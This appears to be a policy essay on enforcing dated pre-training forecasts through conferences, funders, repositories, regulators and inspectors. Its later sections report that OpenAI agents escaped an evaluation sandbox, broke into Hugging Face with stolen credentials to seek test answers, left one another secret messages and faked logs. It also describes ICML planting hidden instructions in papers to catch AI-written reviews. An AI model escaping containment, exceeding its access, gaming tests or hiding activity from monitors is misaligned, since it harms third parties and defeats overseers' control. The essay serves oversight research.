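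NeurIPS is much stricter about whether the checklist is answered than about whether the answers are true. It tells reviewers to treat the checklist as one factor in their evaluation, but nobody has to verify each answer. For example, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) answered "N/A" to the question of whether their paper, *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, specifies all the details of training and testing. They wrote that the details "do not apply to our experiments", although the guidelines reserve "N/A" for papers without experiments. The mistake probably does no harm, because they mainly studied models that other people had trained. But a program that checked only for an answer would also accept "N/A" from someone who had trained ten models and recorded nothing.

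The same checklist has a question on whether authors have documented new models or datasets well, and the guidelines recommend a structured template covering training and limitations. NeurIPS could easily add a question about whether authors wrote down their expectations before training, but without other measures, authors would just answer "yes" and nobody would check.

### Ethics review

Reviewers at NeurIPS can still flag a paper for a second review by ethics specialists. In 2026, papers get this second review mainly when someone involved in the ordinary review raises a concern (NeurIPS, 2026). Each ethics reviewer takes up to five papers, comments on the risks and recommends ways to reduce them. Ethics reviewers can't reject a paper, but the program chairs, who run the reviewing, can do so in rare cases of gross violation.

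The table combines figures from Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021), in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, and NeurIPS (2023). The first row leaves out the separate track for datasets.

| Year | Submissions | Papers flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 | 4.4% |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | 3.8% |

Ethics review rarely blocks a paper. In 2021 the chairs rejected one main-track paper on ethical grounds, set conditions for eight others, and eventually accepted all eight. Bengio and colleagues wanted the process to educate authors rather than police them, so a low number of rejections doesn't by itself mean it failed.

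A more serious weakness is that flags depend on who happens to review the paper. In an experiment that year, two independent committees reviewed each of 882 papers. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Random flagging would have produced an overlap of about

23 × 22 / 882 ≈ 0.6 papers

so the reviewers did better than chance, but each committee missed most of what the other found. Late in the process, the chairs searched the submissions for keywords and found more papers that reviewers should have flagged, including some that used datasets withdrawn by their creators for ethical reasons.

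Ethics reviewers also found that the checklist's pointers to relevant passages weren't enough, and usually had to read the whole paper. A conference that required training accounts should therefore not rely on reviewers' flags to decide which ones get a close reading. It could instead choose accounts at random, which would at least treat authors equally, and use a keyword search to add papers on obviously sensitive subjects such as pathogens.

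### Metadata for datasets

A newer NeurIPS rule comes closer to what training accounts would need. In May, NeurIPS (2026) announced that anyone submitting a dataset to its evaluations and datasets track must supply "responsible AI" metadata, which covers the dataset's limitations, known biases, sensitive information, intended uses and social impact. Authors put this metadata in a Croissant file, a standard description of a dataset that software can read.

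A program checks whether the dataset's web address works and whether the required fields are present, then gives reviewers a report. The reviewers judge whether the authors have documented the data adequately. NeurIPS tells reviewers that it has already desk-rejected submissions that clearly lacked a valid file. Reviewers should also flag any empty or placeholder text, which can lead to rejection too.

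This division of work would suit training accounts too, but the rule currently covers only datasets. The student with the medical summariser would have to describe the 5,000 notes if submitting them as a new dataset, but wouldn't have to forecast what a model would learn from them. NeurIPS could extend the format to models by adding fields for each prediction, its probability, the test and the result.

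### Stricter rules at other venues

ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for the main conferences on language processing, based its checklist largely on the NeurIPS one but is stricter about the answers. Since December 2024, it has been able to desk-reject papers whose authors fill in the checklist misleadingly or carelessly, for instance by answering "yes" to questions that don't apply or by giving no section numbers. It also announced that EMNLP 2025 would publish the checklists with accepted papers, which would let readers compare the answers with the work.

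ACL Rolling Review introduced its *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* because reviewers were flagging too many papers. Reviewers have to justify each ethics flag, and ethics chairs assess the flags before they assign a full review. Requiring a reason should reduce false alarms, but it might also discourage a reviewer who has a vague but justified worry.

The threat of rejection gives authors a reason to take more care. However, adding a section number to every answer is much easier than making sure every answer is true, so a careless author could satisfy the most visible part of the rule without thinking any more carefully.

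ICML's rules could help with false accounts of training. Its *Peer-review Ethics* forbids knowingly inaccurate statements and requires authors who discover a significant error before publication to report it, then correct or retract the paper. ICML also publishes each accepted paper's original submission with the reviews and the authors' replies. If that submission included a training account, the authors couldn't quietly rewrite a failed prediction for the final version.

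ICML has also tested whether reviewers kept a promise not to use AI in their reviews, and in 2026 it rejected papers by reviewers who had broken it. Agarwal and colleagues added an instruction to each paper, invisible to human readers, for any AI system to include two particular phrases in its review. They chose the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a person was extremely unlikely to use both by accident. This method detected 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, even though most of the people who broke the rule could have avoided detection with a little effort. A person checked every case. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 1 in 10,000.

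ICLR uses software in a similar way to flag papers that AI may have written, and acts only when a senior reviewer finds concrete evidence, such as an invented reference. An audit of training accounts could follow both examples by having a person confirm each suspected violation before anyone is punished. This audit would be harder to run, because no hidden phrase can reveal whether an author believed a forecast. Auditors would have to focus on things that leave a record, such as when training began and which tests the author ran.

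### When an account turns out to be false

A training account can be wrong because an honest forecast failed or because the author lied, for instance by writing the account after seeing the results or by reporting a test that nobody ran. A failed forecast is useful to know about and shouldn't lead to any penalty. If it did, authors would soon predict only what was obvious.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the largest machine learning conferences have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper after publication and no way for authors to attach a correction. Journals can do both. One paper that Schaeffer and colleagues discuss has nearly 14,000 citations, although its second author has said publicly that the other author's results were not reproducible. Readers would have to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet.

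A proposed "Refutations and Critiques" track would have reviewers assess criticism of published papers and let the criticised authors take part in the review. Critics would have much longer than the few weeks an ordinary reviewer gets, and dated predictions with pass marks would make their work easier. But few researchers would spend months checking an obscure student project, so the track would mostly correct famous papers.

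NeurIPS already has some of the powers that Schaeffer and colleagues found lacking. Under its handbook (NeurIPS, 2026), it can investigate a violation of its code of ethics at any time, even after the conference, and can revoke a paper's publication status. Revocation would be a suitable penalty for a fabricated account but far too harsh for an honest error, which needs a visible correction.

NeurIPS is also trying out the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, a venue for studies that repeat earlier work, as an official track in 2026. Its main track accepts papers about negative results only if the result is surprising and the authors analyse it in depth. An experiment that merely turned out differently from what they had hoped doesn't qualify. Most failed predictions about training would therefore never become papers, and a registry would have to record them.

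### Funders and universities

Funders can ask researchers for documentation before they train a model. Stanford University has tried something similar with its Ethics and Society Review (Bernstein et al., 2021). Applicants to participating grant programmes must write a statement of the risks their project poses to society and commit to ways of reducing them. A panel of academics from several disciplines reads the statement and may ask for changes. Researchers don't get the money until they have completed the process.

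In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals for an AI grant programme. All the researchers who answered a survey were willing to go through the process again, and 58% felt it had influenced the design of their project. Few people answered, so the 95% interval for the 58% figure runs from 37% to 77%. The respondents were also judging their own projects, and there was no comparison group. Even so, this is better evidence than exists for conference checklists, because the researchers could still change their plans and a reviewer with power over them was asking questions.

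Stanford's statement is about harm to society and doesn't require a forecast of training. A funder could add one, but researchers often apply for money a year or more before they train a model, and the plan will have changed by then. A promise in the grant to file an account before each major run would work better. The funder could then withhold a small final payment until the researcher reported how the predictions turned out.

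Many student projects have no grant. A university could still reach those that use its shared computers by setting the software that schedules large jobs to require the number of a filed account. The job would start as soon as the student entered a valid number. The check would miss students who train small models on their own laptops or rent computing power from a company. Their supervisor is probably the only person who could ask them for an account.

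### Repositories

Hugging Face encourages people to write model cards but lets them upload a model without one. Its content rules mainly cover the contents and possible uses of a model or dataset, such as malware or sexual material involving children. Staff can restrict or remove uploads that break these rules. In June 2022 the company disabled access to GPT-4chan, a language model that Yannic Kilcher had trained on posts from a forum notorious for abuse, but the model was already public by then.

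Hugging Face could refuse any upload that doesn't link to an account of how the model was trained. But it hosts more than two million models, so it could check only that the link worked, and many people would link to stock wording or host their models elsewhere. The company also has a commercial reason to keep uploading easy. A milder rule would label each model as documented or undocumented and let users filter their searches by that label. A hospital looking for a summariser could then exclude undocumented models, which would give developers who want such users a reason to document theirs.

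arXiv, the main repository for AI papers that haven't yet been through peer review, asks for even less. Its moderators check that a paper belongs in the subject and is of scholarly interest. They don't review the methods, and authors don't have to complete a checklist or an impact statement. arXiv does tighten its rules when it has to. In October 2025 its computer science section stopped accepting survey articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. That rule works because somebody else has done the reviewing, and arXiv could treat training accounts in the same way by asking only for a registry number.

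A researcher who posts a paper on arXiv and the model on Hugging Face can reach most of the field without satisfying any conference's rules. Hecht and colleagues noticed this gap in 2018 and wanted technology journalists to ask about the harms of unreviewed work, but journalists will never hear of most student models.

### The precedent of clinical trials

Medical journals once had the same timing problem as AI conferences. They saw a trial only after it had finished, so its organisers could hide an unfavourable outcome or not submit the paper. In September 2004 a group of leading journals, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, announced that they would publish a trial only if its organisers had registered it publicly before enrolling the first patient. The rule applied to trials that started from July 2005, and trials already under way had until 13 September 2005 to register.

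Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, found that the number of trials on the main American registry rose 73% in five months, from 13,153 to 22,714. Part of the increase came from a one-time rush to register older trials. Still, by making registration a condition of publication, the journals had changed what researchers did at the start of a trial.

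Journals were less successful at making researchers register trials properly and keep to what they had registered. *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Mathieu et al., 2009) examined 323 published trials. Only 147 had a registration that named a clear main outcome before the trial ended. In 46 of those, or 31%, the published outcomes differed from the registered ones. Editors and reviewers could have found these differences by comparing the paper with the registration, but evidently they often didn't.

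Many researchers also fail to report results, even when the law requires it. A US law of 2007 obliges the organisers of many trials to post their results on the registry within a year of completion. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that, of 4,209 trials due to report, only 41% had done so on time and 64% had reported at all. The government could have imposed fines of more than $10,000 a day but had imposed none.

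The most useful lesson for training accounts is that a venue can influence what happens before training by requiring proof of when it happened. The leading venues would do better to act together, as the journals did, because otherwise authors can submit to whichever one requires less. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR would be the obvious group. The trial figures also suggest that organisers should collect the outcomes when authors submit the paper, while they can still reject it, although this would miss projects that never become papers.

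The comparison with drug trials fails mainly because small models are cheap to retrain. A drug company can't secretly run a trial on 3,000 patients, see the results, then register the trial and run it again, but a student can train a small model on Monday, file a perfect forecast on Tuesday and repeat the training on Wednesday. The registry would show the dates in the right order, but the forecast would be worthless. If authors had to disclose earlier runs, the student would have to lie, but an auditor would have trouble proving it if the first run took place on a laptop. The problem shrinks as models become more expensive to train, because a second run then costs a significant amount of money and usually leaves records on a shared computer.

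Trials also have a definite start and a main outcome that the organisers choose in advance, whereas machine learning researchers often change direction several times a week. They would need to be able to amend their account as they worked, and the registry would need to keep every dated version so that readers could tell whether the researchers had changed their plans or only how they described them.

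### A rule for a conference, step by step

A conference could combine a dated registry, like those used in medicine, with the checks that AI venues already use. The conference would use the one-line declarations described earlier and the same four triggers for a full account.

1. The organisers of several leading conferences agree on one form and one registry, and announce the rule at least a year before it takes effect. Models whose training started before then are exempt.
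2. Before training, the author files either a declaration or a full account. The registry gives it a date and a number and keeps the text private. The author must also mention any earlier run on the same data.
3. When submitting the paper, the author enters the number and lists every prediction with its outcome, including failures and tests that nobody ran. Software checks that the filing is older than the stated start of training and that no part is blank. Authors have three days to fix a fault before the paper gets a desk rejection.
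4. One reviewer reads an anonymous copy of the account beside the paper and reports whether the training matches the plan and whether any prediction has gone missing. The reviewer may not mark a paper down because a forecast failed.
5. After the conference has accepted its papers, the organisers randomly choose one in ten of those with full accounts. Two auditors ask for the training logs and test results and compare them with the account. The authors can reply before anyone makes a decision.
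6. Authors correct honest mistakes in the published version. If they invented a test or lied about when training began, the program chairs revoke the acceptance.
7. The conference publishes the account with the paper, except for details that could help someone do harm, and reports how many audits found a serious problem.

The audits would be manageable. Suppose a conference gets 21,600 submissions, half of which need a full account, and accepts a quarter of them. It would then have 2,700 accepted papers with accounts and would audit 270 of them. If two auditors each spent four hours on every audited paper, the work would take 2,160 hours. At five papers per auditor, the conference would need 108 people, about as many as the 105 ethics reviewers NeurIPS recruited in 2021. There would also be enough time, since NeurIPS scheduled its 2026 decisions for 24 September, about ten weeks before the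 conference.

The threat to a dishonest author would be modest. If an audit exposed half of all fabricated accounts, someone who fabricated one would have a 5% chance of being caught each time a paper was accepted. Over ten accepted papers the chance would be

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

A 5% risk of losing one paper may not deter someone desperate to publish. ICML already reserves the right to reject all of an author's submissions for some offences, which is a much stronger threat. If a paper contains hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI reviewers, ICML can apply this penalty even to co-authors who didn't know about them. For training accounts, it would be fairer to limit the heavier penalty to people who knew about the offence, since a student may not know what a senior colleague filed.

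For the medical summariser, the auditors would start with the date of the account and the log of the training run, then ask for the clinician's counts of unsupported facts and the ranking of each planted code. They couldn't see the patients' notes without the hospital's permission, so they might have to accept the counts or ask someone at the hospital to repeat a few. If the student had written in advance that no clinician was available, the paper could still pass without any counts, as long as the student admitted in it that the test was never done.

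A company that sells a model and publishes no paper could ignore all seven steps. The student could too, if they gave the summariser directly to a hospital.

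## Enforcement by regulators, courts and outside inspectors

A company that never submits a paper to a conference still has to obey the law where it sells its models. Regulators can demand internal records and impose fines, which conference organisers can't. But the laws on AI documentation cover few developers, and officials have only just begun to enforce them. None of these laws requires a training account, so the best guide to how governments would enforce one is how they have handled the documents they already require.

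### The AI Office's powers

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU AI Act since August 2025, but the AI Office couldn't punish anyone for ignoring them until 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that officials can use in sequence:

- Under Article 91, they can demand a developer's technical documentation and other evidence that it is complying.
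- Under Article 92, they can evaluate a model if the documents are insufficient or if the Act's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. They can appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model and its source code.
- Under Article 93, they can require a developer to comply with the Act or reduce a risk. In the most serious cases they can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, warns that a developer can also be fined for giving officials inaccurate information, so if the Act required a dated training account, a developer that gave a false date could be fined.

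In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" a "first tool of choice". Officials use them to discuss with a developer how it assesses and reduces risks, and can use their formal powers if that isn't enough. This approach would suit training accounts. An official who asked why a company expected a reward to produce honest answers might learn more from talking to its engineers than from another document, and the company could still change its plan. However, outsiders can't tell whether the talks achieve anything. The Commission can make a company's promises binding if the company offers them in a formal dialogue about a systemic risk, but Christoph warns that if these dialogues produce only vague assurances, developers will conclude that the office wants to avoid confrontation.

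The office may also have too few people. In May 2026, Christoph described the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small and qualified outside evaluators as even scarcer. In a report, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

### The first European requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, did not name the companies that received them (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

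In October, Euronews reported that the EU AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic information requests about incidents that summer in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. Officials had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Virkkunen said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

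The heaviest penalty is to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A Commission spokesman told journalists on 11 September that the Commission could do this "in extreme cases", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. As of early December, there seems to be no public record of the Commission doing so or imposing a fine under these powers. That is unsurprising after four months. When the Commission began enforcing its rules for very large online platforms in 2023, it opened several cases quickly but imposed no fines in the first year.

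*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. One difficulty may be that the Act exempts work done before a model goes on the market, and one of OpenAI's models was unreleased. Training accounts would face the same problem, because training comes before release. The Commission could partly avoid it by requiring developers to date the account before training but submit it only once the model is on the market. But officials would then never see the accounts for models that a company kept for its own use.

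### Penalties under SB 53

California's SB 53 has much smaller penalties. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A large developer can be fined for failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report a critical safety incident, or failing to follow its own safety framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

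The clause covers only large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that trains a model above the compute threshold must still publish a basic transparency report, report critical incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but the clause sets no penalty for failing to do so. The attorney general might be able to act against such a company under a more general law.

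An earlier version of the bill had a maximum penalty of $10 million and required independent audits from 2030. Lawmakers lowered the maximum to $1 million and removed the audit requirement to address opposition, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million every 26 minutes. If breaking the rule let it release a model a week early, and that were worth $50 million, a company that cared only about money would break the rule even if it were certain to pay the penalty. The penalty is more likely to deter companies because it would embarrass them, or because a finding that they broke the law would help other people sue them.

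### The Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI

The Midas Project, the watchdog group that reads OpenAI's system cards, has twice accused the company of breaking SB 53. It first did so in February 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. This was the first model OpenAI rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's safety framework called for special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and the Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

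OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't, although it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on indirect tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, thought the original wording was clear. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

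The September allegation is simpler and concerns a new document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May to meet the requirements of SB 53. The company promised to assess each new model and assign it a tier from one to three for each of four kinds of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company then published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

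OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explains how its practices align with the law. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework has no assessment for loss of control.

If the allegation is right, the maximum penalty would depend on what counts as a violation. It could be $3 million if each of the three releases without tiers counts as one violation, or $12 million if each of the 12 missing tiers does. There seems to be no public ruling on either allegation. At a hearing in August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

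Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, points out that companies choose their own rules under SB 53 and then have to follow them. Outsiders can check a precise promise, such as a tier for every model, more easily than a vague one, so a company that wants to avoid trouble has a reason to promise less. Legislators could avoid this in a law on training accounts by specifying the questions a developer must answer, including the test and the pass mark, and by penalising missing answers but not wrong predictions.

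### An intrusion that SB 53 did not cover

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers. It had also confined them to a sandbox, an isolated system whose only route to the internet was a service that fetched software. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in that service, reached the internet and worked out that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to their test. They then used stolen credentials to get in, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack before OpenAI had linked the attack to its own testing.

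SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. An official from that office told legislators in August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson added that the law isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

The definition of a critical safety incident explains why. It has four categories, and three of them require actual harm:

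- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Nobody died or was hurt at Hugging Face, so the only category left is deception. That category excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, which KQED interprets as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, disagree because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. They think the requirement of increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet, because the attack caused limited damage.

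They were writing in July, when it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. A later investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That makes deception much easier to show, but it doesn't settle whether the risk of a catastrophe had increased.

Legislators' choices partly explain the outcome. They had narrowed some of the categories to incidents that cause harm, and San Francisco Public Press reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that they also weakened a provision on reporting hacking. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The EU was better informed because, Euractiv reported, OpenAI had notified it of the hack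 under the AI Act.

Even if the incident had been reportable, the state would have learned little from the report. A developer has to give only the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would need to know to judge how serious the incident was, such as how secure the sandbox was, what instructions and incentives the agents had, and whether OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before. A training account, which would exist whether or not anyone was hurt, would provide some of this information in advance. It would show how likely OpenAI had thought the model was to cheat on tests or try to escape, and how OpenAI planned to find out.

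### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The unfair competition law covers deceptive business practices in general. A public nuisance is, roughly, something that harms or endangers a whole community, and a court can order whoever is responsible to stop it.

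The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested dangerous models in secure sandboxes under constant monitoring, when in fact it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and had admitted losing control of agents during testing more than 80 times. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

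OpenAI disputes the state's account of its conduct. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The spokesperson also said that the company takes such behaviour seriously and has worked constructively with the attorney general's office. No court has decided whether the allegations are true.

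The case shows how a general law can apply to documents that no AI law requires. If a company publicly states that agents can't leave its test environment, a court can compare that statement with the company's logs. Under California's unfair competition law, the state generally has to show that a statement was likely to mislead people, not that the company meant to mislead them. Florida made a similar argument in June, when it accused OpenAI of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI*).

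### Whether lawsuits discourage candour

A law against deception shouldn't discourage honest forecasts, because a company that writes "we think there is a 20% chance that this model will try to leave its sandbox" hasn't falsely reassured anyone. A company is safest under such a law if it either states the risk frankly or publishes nothing.

But the state also argues that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them anyway. In its complaint, it calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and points out that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. A company's warnings can therefore help show that it knew about a danger. A lawyer who read the 20% forecast before training might advise the company to write 2%, or that the risk "can't be excluded".

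Companies that disclose problems also attract more attention than those that don't. Arnold and Llerena expect this to continue while reporting is mostly voluntary, and OpenAI's complaint that the state has singled it out fits their prediction. OpenAI itself supplied the figure of 80 losses of control, and other laboratories may not have kept count. This is a good reason to require reports from every company with a comparable model, because a frank company would then no longer stand out.

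It is too early to say how much the lawsuits have changed what companies write. OpenAI kept disclosing incidents during the state's investigation. On 30 September it said it had notified 100 outside organisations about misbehaviour by its models, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. But if its answers to the subpoenas were as thin as the state alleges, it was much less open with a possible opponent in court.

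Legislators could protect honest forecasts. SB 53 already exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. American securities law has gone further since 1995, shielding companies from some lawsuits over forecasts that come with meaningful warnings. A law on training accounts could provide that a forecast of harm isn't by itself proof of fault, while leaving a company liable if it lied about the forecast or ignored the result of its own test.

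Suppose a developer writes in its account that a model has a 20% chance of trying to escape, and names a monitoring test that would reveal an attempt. The account is evidence of care if the developer runs the test, sees an attempt and stops the model, but if it never runs the test, the account is evidence that it knew of the danger and did nothing. Fear of creating such evidence might persuade some companies to leave the danger out, so the law would also have to make them answer a fixed question about it. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that a company has a reason to do fewer risk assessments if it must report only what they find and no rule sets a minimum.

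### Inspectors inside companies

A regulator can't tell from the text of a training account whether the developer believed it. Someone working inside the company might be able to tell by looking for earlier versions, comparing the account's date with the training logs and asking engineers what they had expected. They could also find out whether the company wrote its forecast after it had done the same run.

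Three arrangements from 2026 differ in what inspectors could see and what the company could stop them from publishing. The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack with OpenAI's permission. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. In November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organisations.

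| Inspectors | What they can examine | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, on the Hugging Face attack | Events between 26 June and 13 July | The dates and subjects covered |
| Six METR staff at Anthropic | Much of what employees can see | Narrow redactions, but no veto over reports |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | Whatever falls within each organisation's agreed scope | Redaction of confidential information; it can also request delays |

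The first investigation was limited to 18 days in June and July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, the investigators also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. Mission Local quotes Calvin, who praised the report but said it contained little about OpenAI's organisational failures. Such failures would be central to a check of training accounts, because the inspector would want to know what the company expected and what it did when events turned out differently.

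The later agreements are a clear improvement, especially Anthropic's, because a company can't easily bury a bad report if it has no veto. However, Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. All these arrangements also depend on the company's consent. An AI company could decline to renew an agreement because it dislikes the findings, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners for that reason.

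Checking a company's accounts of its training runs wouldn't take many inspectors. If the company did 200 substantial runs a year and an inspector spent ten hours comparing each account with the records, the work would take 2,000 hours, slightly more than one person's working year. It is harder to find inspectors who understand the training well enough to notice what is missing and who don't hope to work for the company later.

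California nearly made such checks compulsory in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits of leading AI companies, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Scott Wiener, who wrote both that bill and SB 53, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He has an interest in saying so as the bill's author, but an auditor would at least have had the right to look at OpenAI's testing before July.

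### Whistleblowers

Inspectors depend on employees to tell them where to look, which can put those employees' jobs at risk. In the autumn, OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of them confirmed being the company's contact for METR and Redwood Research during the review of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the employees had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. Outsiders can't tell from this whether the employees revealed something the evaluators needed or were careless with confidential information.

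SB 53 protects some employees who report problems to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to address them. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's disclosure rules. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

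The whistleblower protection in California's AI safety law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from the bill shortly before passing it. *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, from San Francisco Public Press, adds that the law leaves out thousands of junior and mid-level staff, as well as freelancers, temporary workers and board members. The law also does not protect employees who report to private evaluators.

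This would be a serious gap in a law on training accounts, because the person most likely to know that a colleague wrote an account after seeing the results is an engineer on the training team, who may have no official responsibility for safety. California's general whistleblower law would help by protecting employees who report to a public body what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law. If falsifying an account were illegal, an engineer could report it to the attorney general with that protection. Legislators would still need to extend the protection to employees who report to embedded inspectors.

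A whistleblower's report is useful only if somebody can investigate it. Attorney General Bonta's office has announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Hirst and Hossain in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. From January 2027, the attorney general must also publish a yearly anonymized summary of the whistleblower reports the office has reviewed. These summaries will give the first indication of how many employees use the law.

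### Governments as buyers

A government can also ask for documents as a customer. In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to request basic documents, including a model, system or data card, from companies that sell them large language models. An agency could add a training account to the list. The First Amendment objection would be weaker against such a contract term than against a general law, because a company that didn't want to write the account could decline the contract.

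Purchasing rules can also cover models far below any compute threshold. If the student offered the medical summariser to a public hospital, the hospital could ask for the dated account and the clinician's count of unsupported facts before letting a patient read a summary. The hospital would have a strong reason to read both, since it would have to deal with the consequences of a mistake. But purchasing rules would not cover models that nobody sells to the government.

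Governments don't always meet their own disclosure duties either. US agencies must publish inventories of how they use AI. In *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) conclude that the Department of Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, failed to meet even the minimal standards set by the Trump administration. The department can't cite a small laboratory's lack of money or a company's need to protect trade secrets, although it may have security reasons for withholding some details. Enforcement is probably weak because one part of the government has little incentive to punish another. An agency that leaves gaps in its own inventory is also poorly suited to judge whether someone else's account is complete.

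### Federal proposals

The United States has no general law on frontier AI. In the autumn, OpenAI and other developers accepted a nonbinding White House framework that includes more internal oversight and independent audits. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the companies would have to make the commitments more specific.

Members of Congress had made three major proposals by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They would also leave stronger state laws in place.

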